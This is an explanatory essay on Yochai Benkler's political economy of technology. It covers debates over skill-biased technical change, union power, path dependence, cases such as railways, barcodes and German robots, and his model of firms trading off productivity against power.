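# Yochai Benkler on technology, power and productivity

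## What problem is Benkler trying to solve?

Yochai Benkler is a professor at Harvard Law School who has written about the political economy of digital technologies since the 1990s. Political economy is the study of how politics and the economy shape each other. One of his best-known books, *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), is about people who build things like Wikipedia together over the internet. According to Harvard Law School's page *Yochai Benkler*, he now studies capitalism as a whole, and why innovation and growth in market societies come with social struggle, dislocation and crisis.

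Benkler's three blog posts from July 2018, titled *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*, connect the two bodies of work. In them he asked what part technology plays in rising inequality. He thought scholars had spent a quarter of a century on technology and freedom, while critics had written much less about technology and who gets paid what.

He wrote the posts for the Law and Political Economy (LPE) project, home to a movement of legal scholars who study how law distributes economic power. Its members object that certain fields of law came to treat economic efficiency as their only value and stopped asking about power and inequality, a habit David Lebow (2025) describes in a review of *The Anti-Oligarchy Constitution*. *Law and Political Economy in a Time of Accelerating Crises* (Harris and Varellas, 2020), the introduction to the movement's journal, called the conventional understanding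 of state, market and society inadequate. The movement's work on technology owed much to a workshop at Yale in April 2018, which Benkler organised with the law professors Jack Balkin and Amy Kapczynski. In *Law and the Political Economy of Technology*, Kapczynski (2018) named some of the political decisions that order technology, including who owns the intellectual property, how concentrated an industry may become, and who gets access to a technology's inputs and outputs. If those are decisions, then a technology's effect on wages is partly a decision too, but the economists Benkler had in mind reasoned differently.

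### Technology as the cause of inequality

The explanation that Benkler opposes has several versions, which he discusses roughly in the order economists turned to them. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy proposed the first, skill-biased technical change, in the early 1990s. They argued that wage inequality grew because new technology made skilled workers more valuable. In their account, people with more schooling adapt to new tools more readily and get more out of them, so pay should rise with every added year of education. This fitted American wages well in the 1980s but not in the 1990s, when pay picked up at the bottom and the top and stagnated in the middle.

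David Autor and his collaborators dealt with the break by looking at tasks instead of years in school. Machines easily take over routine tasks, both manual (pulling a lever on an assembly line) and mental (typing figures into a spreadsheet). Other tasks are hard to automate, and these are found at both ends of the pay scale. Benkler's examples are creative accounting and cleaning a messy store room. Routine tasks were central to many middle-income jobs, so automation hurt workers in the middle of the pay scale. This version of the theory is behind the popular claim that robots will take all the jobs.

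To explain incomes at the very top, economists turned to Sherwin Rosen's 1981 "economics of superstars". In Chicago Booth's summary, modern technology lets the best performers in a field reach a far larger market and leaves less of it for everyone else. A football star plays to a world audience, and a manager with computers runs a global business, so a small edge over the second best can be worth a fortune. *Digital Abundance Meets Scarce Architects* (2025) fits Rosen's idea to US tax data and puts about 3 per cent of workers in a "superstar economy". That proportion has stayed fairly stable since 1980, while the group's share of national income had almost doubled by 2016. These figures show how far top incomes pulled away but not why, since the same could happen if executives had the power to set their own pay.

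Claudia Goldin and Katz place this explanation in a longer history in *The Race Between Education and Technology*. For the first two thirds of the twentieth century, the United States moved towards high school for everyone, the supply of skill kept up with demand, and wages became more equal. In the last third, the country made no similar commitment to college, and the wages of people without a college education fell behind.

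Benkler finds the same two assumptions in all of these accounts. The first is that technology is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the economy. On this view, engineering's own progress determines what machines can do next, and people's legal rights and bargaining positions have no effect. The second is that markets pay people roughly what they contribute. If one more clerk adds $30 an hour to a firm's revenue, competition among employers should push the clerk's wage towards $30. If software then does half the work, the clerk contributes less and the wage should fall accordingly.

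Anyone who accepts both assumptions will see little for politics to do except help people adapt. Governments can pay for more education, or tax the winners to fund a basic income, though according to the superstar theory, heavy taxes may stop the winners from producing. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the technology could have been different. It is close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines how society is organised. Benkler notes the irony that the early Marx made a similar argument about hand-mills and steam-mills.

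Benkler also expects to be accused of attacking a caricature, and he replies with a point about method. Suppose a researcher finds that wage gaps widen where firms adopt computers, and concludes that the market is rewarding skill. That conclusion holds only if wages reflect what workers contribute and if the balance of power at work did not shape the technology. Otherwise, law or bargaining could have produced the same pattern. This is a strong criticism of studies that leave out institutions. It is weaker against the tradition as a whole, because researchers can measure union membership and minimum wages alongside computers, and because Goldin and Katz do put a political decision, how much schooling to pay for, at the centre of their story. The more damaging objection is the evidence that pay changed differently from decade to decade and from country to country among societies with access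 to the same technology. Benkler quotes the economist Paul Krugman's judgement that the case for skill-biased technical change has "largely fallen apart", and adds that policymakers continued to rely on it.

### Technology as a distraction

In the second post Benkler turns to the labour economists who had long made that factual case. Larry Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued against the skills story for over two decades. Richard Freeman drew early attention to unions, and David Card and collaborators later extended that work. They argue that inequality grew because political choices weakened workers' bargaining power. Congress let the minimum wage lose value, which hurt women in particular. Governments deregulated industries, and employers and legislators attacked unions. Monetary, trade and immigration policy weakened workers further. Managers and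 shareholders could then keep a growing share of the gains from rising productivity, while the median worker's pay stagnated.

On this view, wages depend on power, which Benkler defines as the capacity to impose on others the transactions and prices one wants. The clerk who adds $30 of value an hour may be paid $20 if no other employer is hiring and no union is bargaining. Benkler agrees with most of this, but he objects that it leaves out technology, or at most treats it as a story about robots that diverts attention from decisions about unions and wages. If that is right, he remarks, people who study how technology shapes society are wasting their energy, at least on inequality.

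Benkler argues that employers choose machines with power in mind. He takes an example from Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* The manufacturer Cyrus McCormick wanted to break the iron moulders' union, so he brought in pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. A researcher who counted union members and ignored the machines would see that the union was defeated but not how McCormick did it. Benkler also warns that a left that overlooks technology will be nostalgic for the institutions of an earlier economy, while one that looks only to technology will leave the state and the law to others.

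Benkler is also dissatisfied with a third group of economists, who do treat institutions and technology together. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain growth by the quality of a country's institutions, but in Benkler's reading they leave little room for equality, because institutions must above all keep innovation going. *A Political Economy of Justice*, a 2022 collection that Benkler co-edited, recounts how they and Thierry Verdier described the Nordic countries as "cuddly" capitalism that lives off innovation from more "cutthroat" economies. Benkler is warmer about Acemoglu in the later *After Neoliberalism*. He credits Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's *Power and Progress* with making clear that people fight over the gains from technology, and objects only that the fight starts sooner, over what form the technology takes.

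The division into camps is somewhat too neat. Guy and Skott (2013), in *Technology, power and the political economy of inequality*, had already argued that technology changes incomes by changing the bargaining power of different parties, which they called "power biased" technological change. Benkler was therefore not the first to connect technology and power. He adds the question of where the technology came from.

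Many of Benkler's colleagues in the LPE movement looked for an answer in Karl Polanyi's *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of how England became a market society. In Polanyi's account, large and expensive machines came first. They were profitable only if owners could count on a steady flow of workers and materials, which rural society, with its fixed obligations between lords and peasants, could not provide. The state made that flow possible through enclosure of common land, the Poor Laws and other measures, which turned labour, land and money into "fictional commodities", things that people buy and sell although nobody produced them for sale. The same laws, and the decades of conflict over them, also slowed the change enough for society to survive it. Polanyi called this pairing the double movement. Benkler values the account of institutions but is disappointed that it doesn't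 explain where the machines came from. It treats technology as something society has to adjust to, the same assumption he objects to in Katz and Autor.

Benkler thinks technology is both a product of earlier struggles and a real constraint on what people can do now. He came to this view partly through an argument about his own work.

### How his own view changed

In *Coase's Penguin* (2002), Benkler tried to explain how thousands of strangers could write the Linux operating system without wages or managers. He called this peer production. In *Freedom in the Commons* (2003), he argued that such nonmarket work could play a much larger part in a networked information economy than it had in the industrial one. *The Wealth of Networks* made this case at book length, arguing that cheap computers and connections put the means of producing information into ordinary people's hands, so they could make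 a good deal of their culture and knowledge outside firms and markets.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, discussed the book in an online seminar when it came out, but his concern then was the role of social norms as against legal institutions, which Benkler (2006) addresses in *Response*. Farrell made the criticism about power eleven years later in *Why Coase's Penguin didn't fly* (2017), where he returned to Benkler's 2002 article and to Ronald Coase, the economist that article is named after. Coase had asked why firms exist if markets work so well. His answer was that using a market has costs, such as finding partners and writing contracts, and that firms take over the activities for which those costs are too high. Benkler added a third option, writing that peer production will emerge where organising work among peers costs less than using either a market or a firm.

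Farrell objects to the word "will". The rule assumes that the most efficient way of organising things wins, but powerful people can block a more efficient way that does not suit them. To explain how, he borrows a bargaining game from the political scientist Jack Knight. Two parties both want an agreement but prefer different ones, and the outcome depends on what each is left with if talks fail. Suppose, for illustration, that one way of running a workplace yields 10, of which the boss gets 4 and the worker 6, and another yields only 8, of which the boss gets 6 and the worker 2. If talks fail, the boss finds someone else and still has 3, while the worker has nothing. The boss can hold out for the second arrangement, and the worker will give in, although together they would be better off with the first.

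A follower of Coase would reply that the worker could pay the boss to accept the better arrangement. If the worker handed over 3 of the 6, the worker would keep 3 and the boss would have 7, so both would gain. That works if the two can make such a deal and hold each other to it. Farrell applies the argument to Facebook, whose millions of separate users cannot do this with the company. Nobody negotiates over its terms of service, and leaving means losing touch with friends. In 2017 the internet did run on contributions from ordinary people, but platform owners set the rules and kept much of the gain.

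Benkler replied two months later on the same blog, in *Of Penguins and Power* (2017). He disputed that peer production had failed, pointing to Wikipedia and free software, but conceded that it had not spread far beyond them into critical infrastructure. He said he had written the 2002 article in the language of mainstream economics because economists at the time hardly believed that such cooperation was possible. His other work had been about power since the 1990s, and in *The Wealth of Networks* he says that Hollywood and the record companies would resist and that nothing guaranteed a good outcome. Frischmann (2007), reviewing the book in a law journal, also noted that Benkler frames a "battle" in which incumbents may resist the change. Farrell's criticism therefore fits the article better than the book.

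But Benkler said his "primary mistake" was to watch the old media companies and underestimate the new firms that were building the tools. Those firms became the next incumbents and used their position to lock in their power.

At their most ambitious, activists for free software and open networks had believed that winning the fight over a technology's design could do more for people's independence than winning one over labour law. In his 2018 posts, Benkler wrote that the past decade had made him "more skeptical of this stronger claim". He kept the weaker claim, that design matters in combination with law and other sources of power, and developed it in his later writings.

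### The writings in order

The theme was already there in a lecture of October 2016, Benkler's *Robots and oligarchy*, and in a working paper on oligarchy that *Publications*, the list on his website, dates to September 2017. The main works since then are these:

- July 2018: *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*. In the third post Benkler sets out his own model, in which institutions and ideology shape technology and the economy together.
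- December 2019: Benkler's *Power and Productivity*, the first full statement. Organisations and individuals try to shape institutions, ideology and technology, and in doing so they trade off productivity against power. A version became a chapter of *A Political Economy of Justice* in 2022.
- March 2021: Bar-Gill and Benkler's *Productivity Versus Power*, which restates the trade-off as a model in the style of mainstream economics.
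- 2024: Benkler and Syed's *Reconstructing Class Analysis*, written with the legal scholar Talha Syed. It defines class by unequal relations in the division of labour and in the control of what labour produces.
- 2025: Benkler's *Structure and Legitimation in Capitalism*, a law review article on how law both builds unequal economic relations and makes them acceptable. Benkler's *The Role of Law in Capitalism*, on the LPE blog, gives a short version of the theory.
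- Forthcoming: *The Global Origins of Capitalism*, a history that runs from the founding of Baghdad to the present. The date has moved more than once. The book was at one point due in 2024, and a bookseller's listing for Benkler's *Global Origins of Capitalism* gave 4 May 2026. Harvard Law School now gives 2027.

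## If technology has no fixed path, what steers it?

In the third of his 2018 posts, Benkler looks for a position between technological determinism and the opposite extreme, the view that society wholly decides what a technology is and does. He sums up his position by defining technology as "congealed practical knowledge embedded in material culture", a definition he worked out in emails with Talha Syed, who later wrote with him about class. Practical knowledge is knowing how to do something. It becomes technology once it is built into things people use, which separates a technology from an idea.

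Benkler uses finance as an example. Economists transformed the theory of finance between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s, but in his account bankers could act on it only when the personal computer and the spreadsheet arrived in the early 1980s. These tools let them calculate leveraged buyouts, in which a buyer acquires a company mostly with borrowed money, and collateralised debt obligations, which bundle loans and sell them in slices of differing risk. "Only" is too strong, since the investment firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts carried out a large leveraged buyout, of the manufacturer Houdaille, in 1979, before spreadsheets were common. But spreadsheets let many more people work out such deals, which is enough to support his point that practical tools have effects that published theory alone does not.

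The word "congealed" describes the middle position. Congealed fat was once liquid and will melt again if heated, but until then it keeps its shape. Similarly, people argue over a design, choose it and pay for it, and afterwards it makes some things easier and others harder, including for those who lost the argument. In Benkler's account, a design constrains people in the short to middle term, but they can change it in the middle to long term. He thinks this explains why people fight so hard over technology, since they would not bother if a design had no effect or could not be changed.

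Benkler does not say how long the short term and the long term last, which makes the position hard to test. A company can change an app overnight, while a railway gauge may last a century. Without a time limit, a defender could assign every sign of constraint to the short term and every sign of change to the long term.

### What the position claims

In Benkler's model, institutions and ideology steer technology. He uses "institutions" to mean law, norms, organisational routines and unthinking habits of practice, and "ideology" to mean the mental frame through which people judge what causes what and what is valuable. He treats ideology as a separate force because it can change before institutions do. He points out that the gay rights movement changed what people regarded as love well before it won in the courts and legislatures.

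His position combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Institutions and ideology influence what gets built.
- At any moment, a technology could develop along several workable paths.
- Investment in one path makes the others harder to take.

Much of Benkler's evidence supports the more modest claim that the same technology has different effects in different countries. A determinist could accept much of this and still insist that the technology itself could only have developed one way.

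### Law and the design of machines

Benkler's *The Ends of Law* (2023), drawing on the legal historian John Fabian Witt, provides the best evidence that law affects design. In the late nineteenth century, American law shielded railways and manufacturers from liability for accidents more than British or European law did. American railways ran heavy cars on single tracks, which carried the most freight at the lowest cost but required trainmen and brakemen to work on top of and between the cars. British railways ran lighter cars on double tracks, and their crews could work from safer parts of the train. Deaths among railway workers were 50 per cent higher in the United States than in Britain. American mining companies likewise used explosives and mine layouts that were cheaper than British ones but more likely to cause a collapse.

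Liability influences design by changing a company's costs. Say that a safer car costs $100 more a year to run and prevents injuries that would cost workers $150. The company will use the safer car if it has to compensate its workers. Otherwise, it will save the $100 and leave the workers to bear the $150.

This case supports the claim that law influences what gets built. It also supports the claim that several paths can work, since both countries had working railways. But law was not the only difference between them. American lines crossed long stretches of thinly settled country, where a second track would have been hard to pay for under any accident law. A later change in American law allows a cleaner comparison, within one country. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and railways fitted such brakes to passenger trains. But many freight crews were still setting brakes by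 hand from the roofs of moving cars when Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893. The act spread the safer design by requiring power brakes, along with automatic couplers, on freight trains too.

Benkler also relies on Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the source of the story about Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines. Winner adds that the machines made worse castings at higher cost, and that McCormick gave them up after three years, when the union was gone. If that is right, efficiency cannot explain why he bought them.

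Winner's other example is more famous but less well supported. Robert Moses, who planned New York's parks and roads, built low bridges over the Long Island parkways. Benkler repeats Winner's claim that Moses did this to block the buses that poor and Black New Yorkers depended on, and so segregate the beaches in practice. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) that the rules already kept buses off the parkways, that people could reach the beach by other roads, and that the evidence about Moses's motive is weak. The historian Thomas Campanella later found that the bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway were lower than those on similar parkways of the time, which makes the motive more plausible but doesn't prove it.

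Joerges's point about the rules matters most here, because if a ban was already keeping buses out, the bridges added little. Benkler's idea of congealing suggests a reply, which is that a later government can repeal a ban quickly but would have to rebuild the bridges. Still, he would do better to rest the argument on the railways, because that case doesn't depend on guessing what Moses intended.

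### The same machine in different countries

For barcodes Benkler turns to Watson (2011), in *Barcode Empires*, a comparison of retailers in several rich countries. Barcodes and optical readers gave large retailers an advantage over small grocers, and chains grew in all of them. In Benkler's summary, what the chains did with the gains differed:

| Country | Workers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Squeezed | Squeezed |
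| Denmark and Germany | Shared the gains | Shared the gains |
| United Kingdom and France | Shared the gains | Lost out as retailers took over their functions |

Watson traces the differences to political negotiations that began in the 1960s and 1970s. Retailers needed allies to deal with labour law and with mundane matters such as zoning, and they found different allies in different countries.

Watson's conclusion is about how companies use technology, not how the barcode was designed, so the case supports the modest claim about effects. Other research suggests that society also affected how far the scanners spread. Beck, Grajek and Wey, in *Hypermarket Competition and the Diffusion of Retail Checkout Barcode Scanning*, followed ten European countries from 1981 to 1996. The countries differed more in how many shops eventually adopted scanning than in when or how fast they did, and competition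 from hypermarkets seems to have lowered that final level.

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen gives institutions an even larger role, and the barcode a smaller one. Barcodes may have helped American chains grow, but they did not create them. According to *Supersize me*, an MIT News article on Thelen's 2025 book about American retail, *Attention, Shoppers!*, the United States already had 130,000 chain stores by the 1930s, some four decades before supermarkets began to scan barcodes. American antitrust law was lenient towards large corporations and hard on cooperatives, which might have been another way to reach a large scale. Large retailers in Britain, Germany, Denmark and Sweden faced much less favourable rules, according to the publisher's description of the book.

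Robots are Benkler's most prominent case, and the one where he goes furthest beyond his source. He writes that German manufacturers, including carmakers, use more robots than American ones, yet employment in these industries has not declined, though new hiring has slowed. He says Wolfgang Dauth and collaborators attribute the difference to the role German institutions give to unions.

In 2014 Germany did have far more industrial robots per thousand workers than the United States, 7.6 against 1.6. But Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2017), in *German Robots*, the version available when Benkler wrote, calculated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 between 1994 and 2014. This was nearly 23 per cent of the decline in German manufacturing employment. New jobs in services made up for the loss. Existing factory workers became more likely to keep their jobs, and the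 loss fell on young people whom the factories did not hire. Dauth and colleagues thought it plausible that unions and works councils had accepted lower wages in return for job security, and offered this as a hypothesis that fitted the pattern.

The published version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), tests this more closely by comparing 402 local labour markets over the same twenty years. The researchers had no count of robots in each place, so they predicted it from local industry. They multiplied each industry's share of local jobs in 1994 by the number of robots it added per worker nationally, and summed the results. Carmakers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers, so a district with a tenth of its jobs in carmaking would get more than 10 per thousand from that industry alone. The average prediction for a district was 4.6 per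 thousand.

A boom in German car sales could raise both robot purchases and employment, which would hide any job losses the robots caused. The researchers therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in seven other European countries to isolate the part of the growth in robot use that did not start in Germany. They estimated that each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs, and that job gains in services again offset the loss. The manufacturing loss was about half what Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had found in the United States with a similar method.

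Dauth and colleagues then split the districts by union membership. One more robot per thousand workers reduced manufacturing employment by about 0.26 per cent in districts where membership was above the median, and by 0.75 per cent where it was below. Benkler would expect this pattern, but the estimates are so imprecise that the gap could be due to chance. Dauth and colleagues also warn that the two groups of districts may differ in other ways, so unions may not explain the gap.

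Benkler can draw on this research's finding that German factories lost fewer jobs per robot than American ones, perhaps partly because of strong unions. The German losses came mostly from hiring fewer young people. The research also gives some support to his case against skill-biased technical change. The 2021 version found no sign of it, because workers with and without degrees fared about the same. The large gap was between workers who stayed at their original plant and those who had to leave. But the research cannot support the claim that institutions influence what gets built, because it compares places, not robot designs.

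Using Germany twice raises a further difficulty. Wortmann (2016), in *The Institutions of German Retailing within the German Variety of Capitalism*, notes that the institutions of German retail often differ from those of core industries such as carmaking. "German institutions" may therefore mean different things in a supermarket and a car plant.

Benkler uses household appliances for a different purpose, to warn against explaining everything by law. Research by Daniele Coen-Pirani and collaborators indicates that appliances helped married women to take paid work, mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. In the same years, Congress banned sex discrimination in pay and employment, the contraceptive pill spread, states introduced no-fault divorce and the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*. Benkler argues that beneath these changes people were fighting over what it meant to be a woman, a wife or a mother,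 and that an account limited to washing machines and statutes would miss most of what mattered. This is a reasonable argument for including ideology, but so much changed at once that it is hard to say how much was due to ideas. Benkler also does not argue that the women's movement altered the appliances.

### How a path closes

The claim that investment closes off alternatives is a claim about path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later alternatives costlier and less likely. If two designs each cost $100 to make, and each round of investment cuts the cost of the design that receives it by a tenth, then after five rounds spent on one design, it costs about $59 and the other still costs $100. The neglected design might have become just as cheap, but anyone who backs it now must accept years of losses to find out. Engineers' training, suppliers and technical standards add to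 the gap.

Benkler's example is the "cobot", a robot that works alongside a person instead of replacing one. He expects German companies, whose workers are well protected, to invest in cobots. He expects American and Japanese companies to invest in robots that replace labour, the American ones because their managers and shareholders want to keep more of the income, and the Japanese ones because they face an ageing population and little immigration. Each country's engineers would then get better at building the kind of robot their companies had invested in.

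This is the only one of his cases that covers all three claims, and it is a forecast. He cites no figures on what each country's companies invested in. The cobot's origin also complicates the national pattern, because two engineers at Northwestern University, near Chicago, invented it in the 1990s with support from General Motors. That supports the claim about several paths, since the other path was available to Americans. A researcher would have to show whether American institutions then led companies away from it.

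*A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in *The Ideas Letter*, makes a similar argument in which investors make the choice. It argues that technical promise alone is not enough, and that which innovations mature depends on how a society organises investment and who controls it. Institutions could therefore pick a path without anyone in government meaning to. If investors want to save on wages, for example, they will fund engineers who can help them do so.

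Closed paths can also reopen. American freight railways had invested in hand brakes for decades when Congress made them switch. Path dependence in Benkler's sense is therefore a matter of how much it costs to switch, and a determined government can sometimes pay that cost or make companies pay it.

### Have economists already said this?

Benkler's charge that mainstream economists treat technology as exogenous is too broad. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to save it. From the late 1990s, Acemoglu developed this idea into a theory of "directed technical change", in which companies choose what kind of technology to invent based on what will be profitable.

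A company might design a tool either for graduates or for workers without degrees. In a simplified version of the theory, the profit from each tool is proportional to the price of what its users make times the number of users. If the number of graduates doubles and the price of what they make falls by a fifth, the graduates' tool becomes 1.6 times as profitable (2 × 0.8). Companies then design more for graduates, and graduates' pay can rise even though there are more of them. So an economist can use companies' incentives to explain why technology favours skilled workers, instead of taking it as given.

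Benkler could reply that in this theory prices and the numbers of workers steer technology, while power at work plays no part. That distinction was fair in the 1990s, but it is much less so for Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* (2023). In Carroll's podcast *Daron Acemoglu on Technology, Inequality, and Power*, Acemoglu says that British workers gained little from the first ninety years of the Industrial Revolution, and that weavers' wages fell to about 30 per cent of their earlier level. Conditions improved after workers won the vote and legal unions, and after the British began using technology to make workers more productive and not only to automate their work. According to Markus Academy's *Power and Progress*, a summary of a talk by Acemoglu, shared prosperity requires both technology that raises workers' productivity and "institutional and ideological paradigms" that give workers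 a chance to benefit.

Those are nearly Benkler's own terms. They also weaken his objection that the book starts the fight over technology too late, since Acemoglu gives the direction of technology as much weight as the balance of power. Benkler has also borrowed from the economists. His 2021 model with Bar-Gill treats technology as one of several things in which companies, consumers and workers invest, each according to the expected return. He mainly adds legal detail to the economists' account, such as who pays for a crushed hand or who may build a large shop.

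Both versions raise the question of who should steer. *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a hostile review in *Reason*, objects to letting governments and advocacy groups do it, and asks whether Acemoglu and Johnson really regret the word processor because it put clerical workers out of work. Benkler's three claims establish at most that several paths are workable, which doesn't mean that a government would pick a better one than companies do.

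### Can one country choose its own path?

Acemoglu, Robinson and Thierry Verdier's argument about "cuddly" and "cutthroat" capitalism would limit that choice for egalitarian countries. They assume that entrepreneurs work hardest at new ideas when success pays far more than failure. If so, a country that wants a lot of innovation must tolerate inequality. But ideas cross borders, so other countries can protect their citizens well and adopt what the unequal country invents. If the unequal country became generous too, innovation would slow for everyone.

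The argument is about how fast technology advances, while Benkler's claims are mostly about its direction, so both could be right. There is also evidence that the argument doesn't apply to every industry. Dauth and colleagues found that five of the world's twenty largest robot makers were of German origin and one was American. At least in robotics, then, a country with strong unions was inventing technology and not just adopting it. But one industry can't settle the question for innovation as a whole, and the high cost of German labour gave German firms a strong incentive to automate.

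International competition is the harder problem. If German companies made excellent cobots but factories elsewhere found it cheaper to replace their workers, the replacement robots would sell in larger numbers and improve faster, and German manufacturers might have to buy them too. Benkler sees this possibility but declines to predict the outcome. He says Japan's lead in robotics or American financial strength might decide it, though he can also imagine the cobot winning, because the last steps of automation are difficult and because the world has a vast number of low-paid workers whom a cobot could make more productive.

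Benkler's own cases suggest that what steers technology depends on what a company sells. Grocers compete for customers who live nearby, so chains in Denmark and the United States could use the same scanners for decades while treating their workers differently. Walmart took its American methods to Germany in 1997 and sold its stores there in 2006. Car plants lack this protection because their customers can buy cars made under another country's labour law.

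## Why do companies invest in power as well as productivity?

In Benkler's account, a company that falls behind its competitors soon cannot pay for labour, materials or credit, so its managers try to outdo those competitors or avoid competing with them. They can make something better or more cheaply, or they can gain the power to charge more, or pay less, for the same thing. Benkler thinks the need for profit gives them no reason to prefer the first way to the second.

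In *Power and Productivity*, Benkler uses "productivity" to mean how well a society turns its resources into what people need and want. He sees this trade-off between productivity and power as part of a wider struggle over how much of its production a society leaves to markets, and how far people who do business together also have obligations to each other. Depending on the outcome, a market society may become an oligarchy, in which a wealthy few dominate, or a more equal and perhaps more stable democracy.

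### Why everyone has to earn in the market

In *The Role of Law in Capitalism*, Benkler traces the struggle to the dependence of households, producers and states on markets. Most households must buy what they live on, so at least some of their members must work for wages. Producers must buy labour, materials and credit, and an owner who stops making money ends up working for someone else. States rely on taxes from trade and loans from investors, so they have a stake in profits too. In his closing remarks at a Harvard conference in December 2025, Benkler used this reliance to explain why governments have bailed out financial markets since the South Sea Bubble, a British share crash of 1720. Because governments borrow from those markets, they can't let them collapse for long.

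Producers respond by looking for rents, which are income above what a competitive market would pay. Suppose every baker in a town spends $2 making a loaf and sells it for $2.10. One of them buys an oven that cuts the cost to $1.60, and earns an extra 40 cents a loaf until the others buy the same oven. Economists call this temporary gain a quasi-rent. Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who popularised the phrase "creative destruction", argued that the pursuit of such gains drives innovation.

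The baker could also earn the same 40 cents by buying the only flour mill and charging the other bakers enough to raise the price of a loaf to $2.50. Benkler takes this point from Thorstein Veblen, an American economist of the early twentieth century, who called such methods "business sabotage". The baker's accounts look the same either way, even though the new oven saves resources and buying the mill only makes bread more expensive.

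Benkler also draws on Hyman Minsky, an economist best known for his work on financial crises, to explain why investors want rents as well. An insurer can price a fire policy because it knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but nobody knows the odds that a new technology will succeed. As Benkler and Syed explain in *Reconstructing Class Analysis*, investors can't put an efficient price on that kind of uncertainty, so they want evidence that the company will be able to charge well above its costs.

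In his blog post, Benkler says that only firms with reasonable prospects of rents can obtain investment. That is too broad, since banks lend to restaurants and farms against their property. Benkler and Syed limit the claim to business of the scale and style typical of capitalism since the 1870s, which is easier to defend. Even for these businesses, a wide profit margin need not come from power. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that profit is the reward for bearing uncertainty, so some of what Benkler calls rent may be what it takes to get anyone to invest.

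### Who can afford to say no

Power over workers depends on what they can do if they refuse an offer, as in the bargaining game that Farrell used to criticise Benkler's early work. Benkler and Syed call the ability to walk away "staying power". "Withholding power" is their term for the ability to hold back something that production needs, such as labour, land or knowledge. A worker with savings and public healthcare has more staying power than one who needs this week's wages to pay the rent. A union gives its members withholding power, because an employer can replace one machinist more easily than all of them.

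Benkler and Syed define class by lasting inequalities in these two powers. These inequalities arise from control over resources, from skill, and from whether the law treats people as equals. Classical Marxists defined class mainly by who owns the means of production and who takes the surplus that workers produce. Benkler and Syed object that, beyond the barest needs, people have to decide politically what counts as surplus. They also object that defining class by ownership leaves out how a society divides work.

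Race and gender enter the theory because they have determined who could refuse work. In England, according to Benkler and Syed, women and children once produced about half of what rural households lived on, by grazing cows and gathering fuel and grain on common land. Parliament's enclosures took away their rights to use that land, and women and children became the main workforce of the first factories. The historian J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that population growth, not enclosure, supplied most of the new industrial workers. If so, enclosure may still have weakened the bargaining position of families who lost common land, but it did less to create the workforce.

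The American South provides clearer evidence because its laws were specific. In *The Ends of Law*, Benkler describes how states after the Civil War restricted hunting, fishing and open grazing, and targeted counties where most people were Black. As a result, formerly enslaved people could no longer live without working for a planter. Other laws made it a crime to hire a worker away from an employer, or required recruiters from other states to pay high licence fees.

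These last laws help Benkler answer a well-known objection. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that competition should reduce discrimination, because an employer without prejudice can profit by hiring underpaid workers and will bid up their wages. Southern landowners seem to have expected this, and they used the law to stop it. The case shows how racism can be profitable but doesn't explain where it comes from, and Benkler and Syed say they are trying to explain class, not racism.

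### The choice as a model

In Bar-Gill and Benkler's model, companies, consumers and workers can invest in law, ideology and people's perceptions or misperceptions as well as in technology. Some investments raise productivity and others raise the investor's power, and each party chooses between them by comparing the returns from investing a little more in each. Companies and workers have roughly the same interest in productivity, since both can gain from it, but their interests in power are directly opposed.

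In this invented example, a company and its workers share a surplus of 100, the value they create together beyond what each could get elsewhere. The company can make only one of two investments, which cost the same. Investment A is a better machine. Investment B is a campaign to weaken the union. The campaign disrupts production but raises the company's share to 55 per cent.

| | Surplus | Company | Workers |
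|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Investment A | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| Investment B | 95 | 52.25 | 42.75 |

The company picks B, although A would produce 25 more in total. If a new law made B cost 5 more, B would be worth only 47.25 to the company, and the company would buy the machine instead.

Even without the law, both sides would gain if the workers paid the company 5 to choose A. But like Facebook's users in Farrell's argument, the workers may be unable to make such a deal.

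Power is also tempting because a company keeps only part of what it adds to the surplus. With a 40 per cent share, it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar. If the surplus is $100, one more percentage point of it is worth $1, so an innovation must add $2.50 to the surplus to be worth as much to the company. Each point is worth more as the surplus grows, so growth can itself make a fight over shares more likely.

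Today's result also affects how much each side can spend on the next conflict. If each side spends a tenth of its income on lawyers, lobbying and organising, then after A the workers have 7.2 to spend and the company has 4.8. After B the company has about 5.2 and the workers about 4.3. In Bar-Gill and Benkler's model, investments change the resources available for later investment. The model therefore has several equilibria, or stable outcomes, and early choices influence which one a market reaches. A market can get stuck with low productivity and an unequal division. Bar-Gill and Benkler argue that government may have to move it to a better outcome, for instance by changing the return on each kind of investment.

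This model fits awkwardly with Benkler's later work. Benkler and Syed deny that markets are ever efficient in the mainstream sense or tend towards a static equilibrium. They describe long waves in which new methods raise both productivity and inequality, then other firms catch up and politics turns against the winners, until falling profits lead capitalists to look for a new arrangement. The model is still useful for translating the argument into economists' terms, much as *Coase's Penguin* was, because it shows that an economist can arrive at the trade-off without accepting any Marxist premise.

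### When power and productivity rise together

Companies can sometimes increase both their power and their productivity. Benkler calls the consolidation of American railways in the late nineteenth century the "quintessential instance" of an increase in both. Fewer, larger railways carried more goods over longer distances, faster and more reliably. The surviving companies could also raise freight charges and get state governments to help them put down strikes. In the earlier invented example, a merger might raise the surplus from 100 to 120 and the company's share from 40 to 50 per cent. The company would then get 60 instead of 40, and everyone else would still have 60.

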